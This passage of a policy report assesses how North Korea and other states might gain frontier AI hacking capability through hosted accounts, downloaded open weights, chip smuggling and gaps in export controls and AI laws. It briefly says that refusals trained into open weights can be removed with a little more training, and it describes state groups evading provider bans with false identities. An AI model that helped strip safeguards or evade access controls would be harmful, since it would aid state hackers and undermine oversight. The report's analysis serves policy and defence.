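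The study predates models that can carry out much of a network attack themselves. Such models should help a criminal syndicate behave more like a state agency, though they can also help developers find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. In early 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked one of its models. No well-documented case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights has become public, but a successful thief would keep quiet and the developer might never notice the theft.

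### Using a hosted model under a false identity

An account with a hosted service gives access to a frontier model on its release day for a few dollars. The obstacles are the provider's ban on certain countries and users, and its customer identity checks.

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI had closed accounts linked to five state-backed groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The North Korean group, which overlaps with the one most security companies call Kimsuky, had used the models to look for defence experts, write simple scripts and draft text for deceptive emails. OpenAI banned more North Korean accounts a year later. *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use* (Jung, 2025) describes a state video, released soon after those bans, of Kim Il Sung University researchers studying a program about GPT-4. South Korean experts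 quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* believe North Korea uses ChatGPT and similar tools to train hackers.

The uses have become more serious. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, a small number of which succeeded. Anthropic closed the accounts over ten days as it found them.

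These reports show that state groups get access to providers' models, but not how often, because a provider can report only the accounts it catches. A ban does not keep a group out for long if the group can supply another identity. North Korea is unusually good at this, since its IT workers already pass job interviews at foreign companies under other people's names. A worker hired that way may also get access to the employer's AI subscription, which looks to the provider like ordinary business use.

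### Withdrawing access

A hosted model runs on the provider's chips, so the provider can end a user's access at once by closing the account. The user keeps only what it saved, such as code, documents or answers for distillation. The provider can also add filters or replace the model without the user's agreement.

People can run a downloaded model without contacting anyone. Filters that ran on the developer's servers do not come with the file, and users can remove the refusals trained into the weights with a little more training. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models. Licence terms help only against people who can be sued. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence.

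Many people use open weights through a cloud company instead of running them on their own computers. The company can close a customer's account, but the customer can move to another host or download the weights. Once the weights are public, the developer can control only its next release. A copy of GLM-5.2 from June 2026 will have the same ability in 2028, but by then defenders may have used much better models to fix the software it would be used to attack.

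In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky had set up software for running AI models on its own servers. According to 24tv.ua, a Ukrainian news site relaying a Reuters report, the group could use these models to search stolen documents without sending the documents to an outside company, and developers cannot block models that run this way. Genians also found tools for building AI agents and turning speech into text. It believes the group is moving from writing deceptive emails to developing malicious software and automating attacks.

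It is unknown whether the bans of 2024 and 2025 pushed Kimsuky to run models locally. It could have done so just to keep stolen documents private. Genians also found Cursor, a commercial code editor that normally relies on hosted models, so the group still uses outside services that a provider could cut off. The reported findings do not identify the models on its servers, so they show that the group can run models locally but not how capable those models are.

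### Fountain of Wisdom

North Korea's first official chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, raises a similar problem. The AI institute at Kim Il Sung University and a smartphone company called Phurunhanul showed it at a Pyongyang technology exhibition from 19 to 30 October 2026, under a banner advertising a generative model of "our style", the usual phrase for something made domestically. It answers questions about science and technology in Korean and English. The research group 38 North studied the state television footage, and New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* reports its findings.

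Outsiders don't know which model North Korea's Fountain of Wisdom chatbot is based on. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* lists four possibilities. The developers may have trained a model themselves, fine-tuned an open one, built a system that looks up answers in approved sources, or added instructions to an existing model. Outsiders have seen only the chat window, which could look the same in all four cases. The developers disclosed little about the chatbot's size or hardware, and foreigners cannot send it questions and compare its mistakes with those of known models.

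In the footage, a component sorts questions before they reach the model, and a notice forbids users to ask about politics or "uncultured" subjects. Developers would hardly need either if the underlying model knew only science, so it is probably a general one. According to New Atlas, it is most likely an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. This fits the lack of any known North Korean cluster that could train a general model, but an analyst should record it as a probable guess. The banner is not evidence that North Korea can train a large model. The chatbot's modest purpose also doesn't indicate the best the country has, since its hackers would use something else.

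### The end of 2027, without training

North Korea probably could not train a model by the end of 2027 that finds software flaws as well as the best model of late 2025 did, but it can very probably get that ability already by downloading a model. GLM-5.2, which anyone has been able to download since June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's range and did better on the short exercises. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and was among the strongest models of that period.

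Kimsuky already has people who can set up a model, so the remaining doubts are about hardware. Even Kimi K3 needs about 24 modern chips per copy, compared with the thousands that North Korea would need for training. The country's known chips date from 2016 to 2018 and would run a large model slowly, if it fit in their memory at all. Two dozen newer chips would be enough to search a few targets at a time, but searching thousands at once would take many more.

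The answer is less certain for the jump in hacking skill that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If AISI's lag of four to seven months applied, an open model would match them between August and November. K3's results on exploits suggest that it could take longer, and Chinese export rules on new weights could add further delay. Until an open model catches up, North Korea would need a stolen copy or a false account to use that level of skill.

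## Tracing whether chip export controls keep hardware away

North Korea can already download a model that finds software flaws about as well as the best models of late 2025. It would need about two dozen modern chips to run a very large model and thousands to train one. American law has long barred nearly all trade with North Korea, so the question is whether chips arrive despite the rules. Most of the evidence concerns China, the main target of the chip controls and by far the largest buyer they affect.

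### Why governments control chips

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the best ones. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. Almost every step uses American software or equipment, which gives Washington a legal basis for regulating chips made abroad. The foreign direct product rule applies US export law to these chips if their makers used certain American technology to design or produce them.

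Regulators can also add up the computing power of different chips. US export rules measure it as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bits adjusts for chips working faster on shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

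TPP leaves out memory. The H200 has almost the same TPP as the H100 but far more memory, so it runs large models better.

### From the first controls to the H200 licences

On 7 October 2022, BIS, the US export-control office, released the first broad controls on chip exports to China. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the controls covered the whole country because a ban on military buyers alone would have achieved little. Under a policy of "military-civil fusion", China makes its best commercial AI available to its armed forces.

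The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was fast and also exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links and could legally be sold in China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the most famous example of Chinese progress under the controls, on H800s. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* calls the emphasis on link speed a mistake, because manufacturers could understate the speed or make it adjustable after sale. It adds that BIS underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

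The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap in October 2023 by judging chips on both TPP and TPP relative to their size. BIS also extended the licence requirement to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country wherever they operate. The headquarters rule later caused confusion, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS had to confirm on 31 May 2026 that the rule still applied to these companies' foreign subsidiaries.

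In December 2024 BIS added 140 companies to its Entity List, which names foreign firms that need a licence to buy American goods. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, the additions included Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean firms as well as Chinese ones, and were meant to reduce diversion.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the most ambitious rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the last days of the Biden administration. Usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, it was a response to chips reaching China through third countries. BIS planned to require licences worldwide, with close allies largely exempt and most other countries subject to quantity limits, and to control the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until May 2025 to comply, but no company ever had to follow the rule.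 That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Meanwhile Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, whose TPP of about 2,400 was just under the 2023 limit. BIS began requiring licences for it in April 2025 and started granting them that summer. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP.

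In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It now considers them case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits a product's sales to China to half the volume sold to American customers. Sellers also have to check that buyers will not give unauthorised users remote access. The official reasoning was that the change would protect American leadership in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that the extra chips will help China build better frontier models.

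By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 chips to China, according to data from a House committee. That many H200s would equal almost nine of the 102,500-chip clusters in the Grok 4 example. The approved chips have not necessarily been delivered, however, and Beijing has at times pressed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips instead.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

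A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as their data centres began to serve Chinese customers. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* notes an earlier case, in which iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company under US restrictions, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties.

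The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is the answer to this. BIS now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", following a presidential order. The main provisions are these:

- **Data centres.** A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP.
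- **Five more countries.** Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, because BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion there. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.
- **Existing customers.** A data centre that already served restricted companies above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, or "face future export restrictions".
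- **Shopping and social media.** Systems that only recommend products or content need no licence, though the supplier must report them.

The threshold applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading one pool of chips over several buildings. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS requires a supplier to obtain a data centre customer's records of who its users are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. A Singaporean firm that trains models for a Chinese company counts as providing compute to that company.

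According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad, because a data centre must get BIS's permission before it starts serving restricted customers above the threshold. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that suppliers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in writing.

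BIS will review licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not published the criteria or said what happens to a data centre that applies in time but gets no answer within the 90 days. BIS is more lenient with the United Arab Emirates than with the five added countries. It requires a licence for most shipments there but presumes approval.

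The rule's legal basis is open to doubt. For years, BIS told cloud companies that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The House passed the bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026, but it is not yet law. BIS now argues that the 2023 rule already covered chips bought for a restricted company, or used mainly by one, even when the chips were in a third country. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deployments contestable. Given this dispute, it would be wrong to count all the earlier rentals as smuggling, since many companies believed they were lawful.

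### What 12 million TPP allows

Dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP gives about 750 chips, which would cost about $13 million a year to rent at $2 an hour each.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training run took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second and need 780 days, a little over two years, to match it. At the 25 per cent utilisation used earlier in this report, they would need more than three years. A cluster of this size therefore can't train a frontier model, because the leading developers would have moved on to better models long before the run finished.

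The threshold restricts older capabilities much less. 750 chips could complete DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months. They would need one to four years to match Grok 4 with the methods expected at the end of 2027, or about seven and a half months if the customer could also distil a stronger model. The rule limits how many chips a customer can use at once but not the total computation, so unless BIS lowers the threshold, the capability a patient customer can reach will rise every year as training methods improve.

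The threshold is generous for running models. At about 24 chips per copy, 750 chips could run about 30 copies of Kimi K3, which would support a substantial hacking operation.

### Evasion in the court record

Operation Gatekeeper is a well-documented smuggling case because one of the defendants admitted his part. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 sales, federal prosecutors in Texas announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using false shipping papers and money from China. Prosecutors also charged two other men. At about $25,000 a chip, that would be some 6,400 chips, about three times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

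A larger case is still before the courts. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro, including one of its founders. They allege that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that the defendants helped to divert servers from those sales to China and used dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

By November 2026 the US government had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. The count is a poor guide to the size of the trade because it depends on how many investigators are looking, and nobody knows what share of smugglers they catch.

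### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought large quantities of Nvidia's chips, is the best-known suspected case. No court has found that it broke the law.

Megaspeed allegedly moved advanced chips to Chinese companies in breach of US rules. Tom's Hardware cites an October 2025 investigation that put the chips' value at about $2 billion, and a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after Nvidia placed Megaspeed on a "no sell" list. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission for the shipments. Megaspeed describes its business as lawful, and in December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers.

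Officials have confirmed less than that. Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026) summarises a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments on 16 November. Commerce began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed the next month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which is still open. Singapore separately investigated, among other things, possible false declarations about server purchases. Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) reports that the Singaporean authorities suspected the former chief executive of giving inaccurate information about her role, but found insufficient evidence that she had committed a crime. That finding did not settle where the chips went.

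Accounts of the American investigation also conflict. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that Commerce stopped its work after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, but the joint statement describes a handover to the Justice Department. The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive resigned over personal matters that included his reported relationship with Megaspeed's former head. The remote-access rule came out days later. The allegation against Megaspeed is serious but unproven, so its $2 billion should be left out of any total of confirmed smuggling.

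### Inspectors abroad

BIS posts export control officers overseas to check that goods are where the buyer said they would be. In 2025 it had about a dozen, and only one covered South-East Asia and Australia, according to the CNAS report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). Four of the five countries that BIS added to its licensing list in November 2026 are in that officer's region.

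The November rule makes the job harder because an inspector can count the servers in a building but cannot tell from them who is using them over the network. BIS therefore depends on data centres to identify their own customers and on suppliers to check. Governments in the region could help. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. BIS has threatened import restrictions and stricter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

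### How many chips get through

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI later estimated that the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Both estimates rely on press reports, sellers' claims and trade data, and the ranges are so wide that analysts are better off using them than the central figures.

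The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its rules in spring 2025. At $25,000 to $50,000 a chip, depending on how much of the server the price includes, that is 20,000 to 40,000 chips, or an annual rate of 80,000 to 160,000. This roughly matches the CNAS estimate, although the two figures may rely on some of the same sources.

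Russia is also a destination. Bloomberg reported in October 2024, from trade records, that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 AI servers worth about $300 million there in five months. At eight chips per server, that would be about 8,900 chips. If they were all as fast as H100s and worked together, they could repeat Grok 4's final training run in a little over three years, compared with more than 23 years for Yandex's known supercomputers.

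### Chips made in China

A buyer can also turn to chips that the United States doesn't control. The leading Chinese designer is Huawei, and the main manufacturer is SMIC. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, although the export rules were meant to stop China's industry at 14/16 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean more advanced manufacturing technology. SMIC made the processor without ASML's best machines by printing the finest patterns in several passes on older ones, which is slower and wastes more chips.

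On paper, Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80 per cent of the H100's speed. Developers have to adapt their software to it, and it needs high-bandwidth memory, which few companies make and which BIS has restricted since December 2024. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026. Huawei may not meet that target, but an increase of that size would soon make Kessler's figure out of date.

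Some of Huawei's supply came from outside China. CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the chips' computing, for companies acting as fronts for Huawei. Each 910C uses two dies, so these would be enough for about a million chips if Huawei had enough memory to go with them. The use of front companies helps to explain a less noticed part of the November 2026 rule, which now requires chip factories and packaging companies to get a licence to ship certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer.

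The table lists the main sources for China. Its rows cannot be added up because they overlap in time and the chips differ in speed.

| Source | Number of chips | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales | nearly 900,000 approved | to May 2026 |
| Smuggling, CNAS | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 2024 |
| Smuggling, Epoch AI | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents | to the end of 2025 |
| Huawei, BIS estimate | at most 200,000 | 2025 |

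Washington has approved more than six times as many sales as CNAS's central estimate for a year's smuggling, so these approvals may be the largest known gap in the controls in 2026.

### Have the controls worked?

Supporters point to China's shortage of computing power, which is evident in the size of its training runs and in Moonshot's pause on new subscribers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Renting chips in Malaysia and paying smugglers are also signs of shortage, since a company would have little reason to do either if it could buy the same chips at home.

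Critics of the controls point to how little Chinese models lag. AISI found that leading Chinese open-weight models were only four to seven months behind in hacking. CNAS had estimated that export controls would put actors on older chips two to three years behind if the controls worked as well as possible. The controls never worked that well. Chinese companies bought H800s lawfully until late 2023, and then had access to rented, smuggled and licensed chips. They could also copy from stronger models. The short lag shows that the controls, as applied, did not keep Chinese models far behind, but it doesn't show how close the models would be without them.

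The other criticism is that the controls made China build its own chip industry faster. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called them a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. He had an interest in selling more chips, but a Chinese company that cannot rely on American supplies does have a reason to accept a worse local chip, and its orders pay for the next version. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the 2023 rules as a bet that time and innovation favoured the United States, even as China tried to replace American technology sooner.

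China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a formal goal in 2015, years before the AI chip controls, so the controls could have sped up this effort but did not start it. The dispute depends largely on whether Huawei lacks customers or manufacturing capacity. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, letting Nvidia sell more would add to China's total without reducing Huawei's output much. If Huawei has spare capacity, American sales would take orders from it and slow its improvement. Kessler's estimate and the shortage of memory suggest that capacity was the limit in 2025, which favours supporters of the controls in the short term. They are weak evidence about 2030, when several more years of guaranteed orders might have made Chinese factories much better.

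On this evidence, the controls have probably reduced China's computing power by a lot but delayed its best models by much less. This difference matters most for uses that need to run many copies of a model at once.

### What could reach North Korea by the end of 2027

Three eight-chip servers are enough to run one copy of Kimi K3. Smugglers have moved thousands of chips at a time, and North Korea's thefts bring in billions of dollars. Export controls are very unlikely to keep three servers out of North Korea, which already gets fuel, machinery and luxury goods past UN sanctions.

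Training a model to match Grok 4 by the end of 2027 would take between 1,700 and 11,400 H100s running for 100 days, or about 200 to 1,400 servers, depending on whether North Korea could distil a stronger model. The shipments to Russia were of that size, so an embargoed state can obtain that many. But they went openly through a country that does not enforce American sanctions against Russia, whereas UN sanctions ban exports of machinery and electrical equipment to North Korea. None of the smuggling cases above had a North Korean buyer. North Korea would probably have to buy in China, where companies are short of the same chips and the authorities could stop a delivery of hundreds of servers.

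North Korea could rent chips instead of having them delivered, but providers in most countries cannot lawfully deal with it, whatever the chips' TPP, and a front company would have to hide its link to North Korea through months of heavy use. By the end of 2027, North Korea can probably get dozens of modern chips and possibly hundreds, but it is unlikely to have several thousand in one working cluster without Chinese or Russian help.

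## Checking whether AI laws reach developers abroad

Chip export rules apply to whoever sells the hardware, while AI laws mostly apply to whoever develops a model or offers it to customers. A state can therefore have strict AI laws that don't apply to a developer in another country. Whether they do depends on the connection the law requires between the developer and the state.

If a law applies to models developed on a state's territory, a developer can escape it by working elsewhere. Moving does not help if the law applies to models sold there, unless the developer has no interest in that market. Many laws also set a minimum revenue or amount of training compute, which exempts smaller developers wherever they are.

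| Rule | Whom it binds | Required link | Who stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | developers of any size, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | offering the model on the EU market | developers with no European users |
| California, SB 53 | developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | no place named in the definition | everyone below 10^26 FLOP |
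| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | much the same group | developing, deploying or operating the model in New York | the same, and models with no tie to New York |
| China, 2023 measures on generative AI | providers of AI services | serving the public in mainland China | internal use, and services only for foreigners |
| White House accord, September 2026 | six companies | a signature | everyone else |

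### The European Union

The EU's AI Act reaches furthest abroad. *Article 2* covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. These developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before they offer the model there.

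The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. *Article 53*, the European Commission's official annotated text of the main provision, exempts open-source models from the documentation duties but not from those on copyright and training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose a systemic risk.

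The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the €15 million limit affects only developers with a turnover below €500 million.

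These duties have applied to model developers since August 2025. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, did not delay them, although some readers thought it had. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the law postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

Mätzler, whose firm represents general-purpose AI developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August. By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to a press report summarised by Uuk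 (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Both companies are American, so the EU is already applying the Act to developers abroad, though so far only by asking questions. An open letter that Uuk describes urges EU leaders to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. It also calls for the EU to check developers' claims itself, because the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models.

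One weak point of the EU's AI Act is that a foreign developer may ignore it. The law firm Freshfields notes that importers and distributors share responsibility for foreign AI systems but not for general-purpose models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines partly fill this gap. Under them, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans counts as the model's provider.

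### American states and China

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat the largest developers almost identically, requiring them to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out two differences that affect foreign developers. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it requires the largest developers to register with the state before they start. California has no register, so its officials must work out whom the law covers. A California court could also hear a case against a foreign company only if the company had some connection to the state.

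The compute threshold excludes more foreign developers than either of these. The largest known Chinese training run used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York but twice the European one. On that estimate, no Chinese developer has come under either state law, even if many Californians use its models, but at least one should count as a systemic-risk developer in the EU if it offers its model there. The thresholds also become less effective as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then in a little over two years developers will be able to match a model that just reaches 10^26 FLOP today using less than 10^25.

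Since January 2026, Illinois's amended Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers in the state. An employer that screens applicants with a Chinese model must comply fully, but the model's developer has no duty under the act.

China's 2023 measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked. The measures don't cover Chinese companies that serve only users abroad, which is one reason Beijing has turned to export rules for published weights.

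A developer can also stay outside a law based on sales by keeping its model in-house. Kwon and Casper found that California and New York cover a large developer's "extensive" internal use of its models through confidential quarterly summaries to officials, but that neither law defines "extensive" or gives officials an independent way to check the summaries. They think the EU's Act probably covers a company that uses its own model inside the EU. None of these laws would clearly apply to a company in Singapore, for example, that trained a powerful model and used it only in its offices there.

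### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. The companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

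The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or testing method. No Chinese or European developer signed it, nor did Microsoft or Amazon. The accord affects foreign groups only indirectly, since better monitoring at the six companies might make their hosted models harder to misuse.

### A game in three steps

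Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe what happens after a state passes such a law as a game between governments and companies.

1. A government decides whether to regulate. It usually starts with conduct on its own territory, where its own agencies can find and punish violations cheaply.
2. Each company complies, leaves the market or evades. Evasion here has a narrow meaning: the company moves an activity to a country with lighter rules but still hopes to serve customers in the first one.
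3. The government puts up with the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad.

In the second step, a company gains from evading the rule if complying would cost it more than moving, taking into account the chance that the government responds in the third step. This depends partly on the product, because a government can seize cars at a port, while a digital service can reach customers from anywhere.

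Google Books is an example of successful evasion. Google scanned the books in the United States, where courts accepted its fair use defence, and displayed extracts to readers in Europe. The scanning could have broken EU copyright law, but it took place outside the EU. American officials prevailed in a similar dispute over email. After a court ruled that Microsoft need not give the FBI messages stored in European data centres, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which obliges US-based companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

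The EU went straight to the third step by including foreign developers in the AI Act from the start. The Act requires them to have a policy on EU copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues call it an open question whether that law covers training outside the EU. A developer that sells in Europe may therefore still have a reason to train elsewhere.

When several governments set rules, a company can also reward a country with jobs and exports for keeping its rules light. Lancieri and colleagues give Ireland as an example within the EU. A large market can instead set the standard for everyone, as when Apple put the EU's required USB-C socket on its iPhones worldwide. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, objects that the EU spreads its rules through conditions on market access, with no say for the people affected.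 This objection is about fairness and assumes that the pressure works.

Lancieri and colleagues doubt that it will work for AI, because governments increasingly treat the technology as a matter of national security. They expect a patchwork of national rules with occasional cooperation. But Uuk reports that the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact in November, after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress.

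### Flags of convenience

In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023), a former intelligence analyst, expects evasion of AI laws to become an industry. He compares AI with hidden money, which its owners pass through trusts and shell companies in several countries until no single authority can follow it. He imagines a firm that wants to flood a neighbouring country's election with misinformation. Its holding company in Bermuda licenses a model from Ireland, trains it on data from a country with weak privacy law, runs it in a Brazilian data centre and banks the profits in Guernsey.

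Nussbaum's second comparison is with shipping. Owners register large ships in Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter rules on safety, tax and working conditions. He argues that avoiding rules this way should be easier with software than with huge steel objects that anyone can track. He conceded in 2023 that the best models still belonged to large firms with much to lose, but expected models to get smaller and spread.

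United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, by its rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, warns that if one country requires rigorous testing of advanced models and another does not, developers may move, and avoiding safety rules may become a competitive advantage. Marwala proposes that countries recognise each other's safety certificates and require auditable records of a model's training and testing as a condition of market access. *When AI Rules Diverge*, on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, adds that firms can work from a permissive country and reach customers in a strict one through intermediaries.

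The shipping comparison is less discouraging than Nussbaum suggests. A foreign flag frees an owner from the rules of the country where the ship would otherwise be registered, but not from those of the port where it unloads. Since 1982, European port authorities have coordinated their inspections of foreign ships, and they detain unsafe ones. The AI Act similarly applies where a product is sold. Training a model in a country with light rules could help a developer escape a law tied to the place of training, but would do little to help it escape one tied to the place of sale.

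The comparison with money fits finished models better than it fits training. A person can send model weights through as many countries as a bank transfer, but a frontier training run needs a site large enough for others to find. The nearest thing to an offshore centre for AI so far is the group of South-East Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, though those customers wanted to get round American chip controls rather than AI laws.

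The United States may be the most attractive country for AI developers seeking light rules. In a shorter account of their work, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the Trump administration's repeal of earlier safety measures in January 2025 as a possible invitation to companies to move there. The country already has the chips, the capital and most of the leading laboratories, so these developers have little reason to choose a small island instead.

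### Could a laboratory leave the United States?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers the opposite case, in which an American laboratory wants to escape US control. The laboratory would have to move its chips, staff, money and model weights abroad, and Redwood Research argues that the president could stop this without asking Congress.

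The first tool is export control. A company that moves controlled chips out of the country is exporting them even if it still owns them, and the president can change the list of controlled items. The second is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It lets a president who declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Redwood Research thinks officials could use it to stop transfers of money and model weights.

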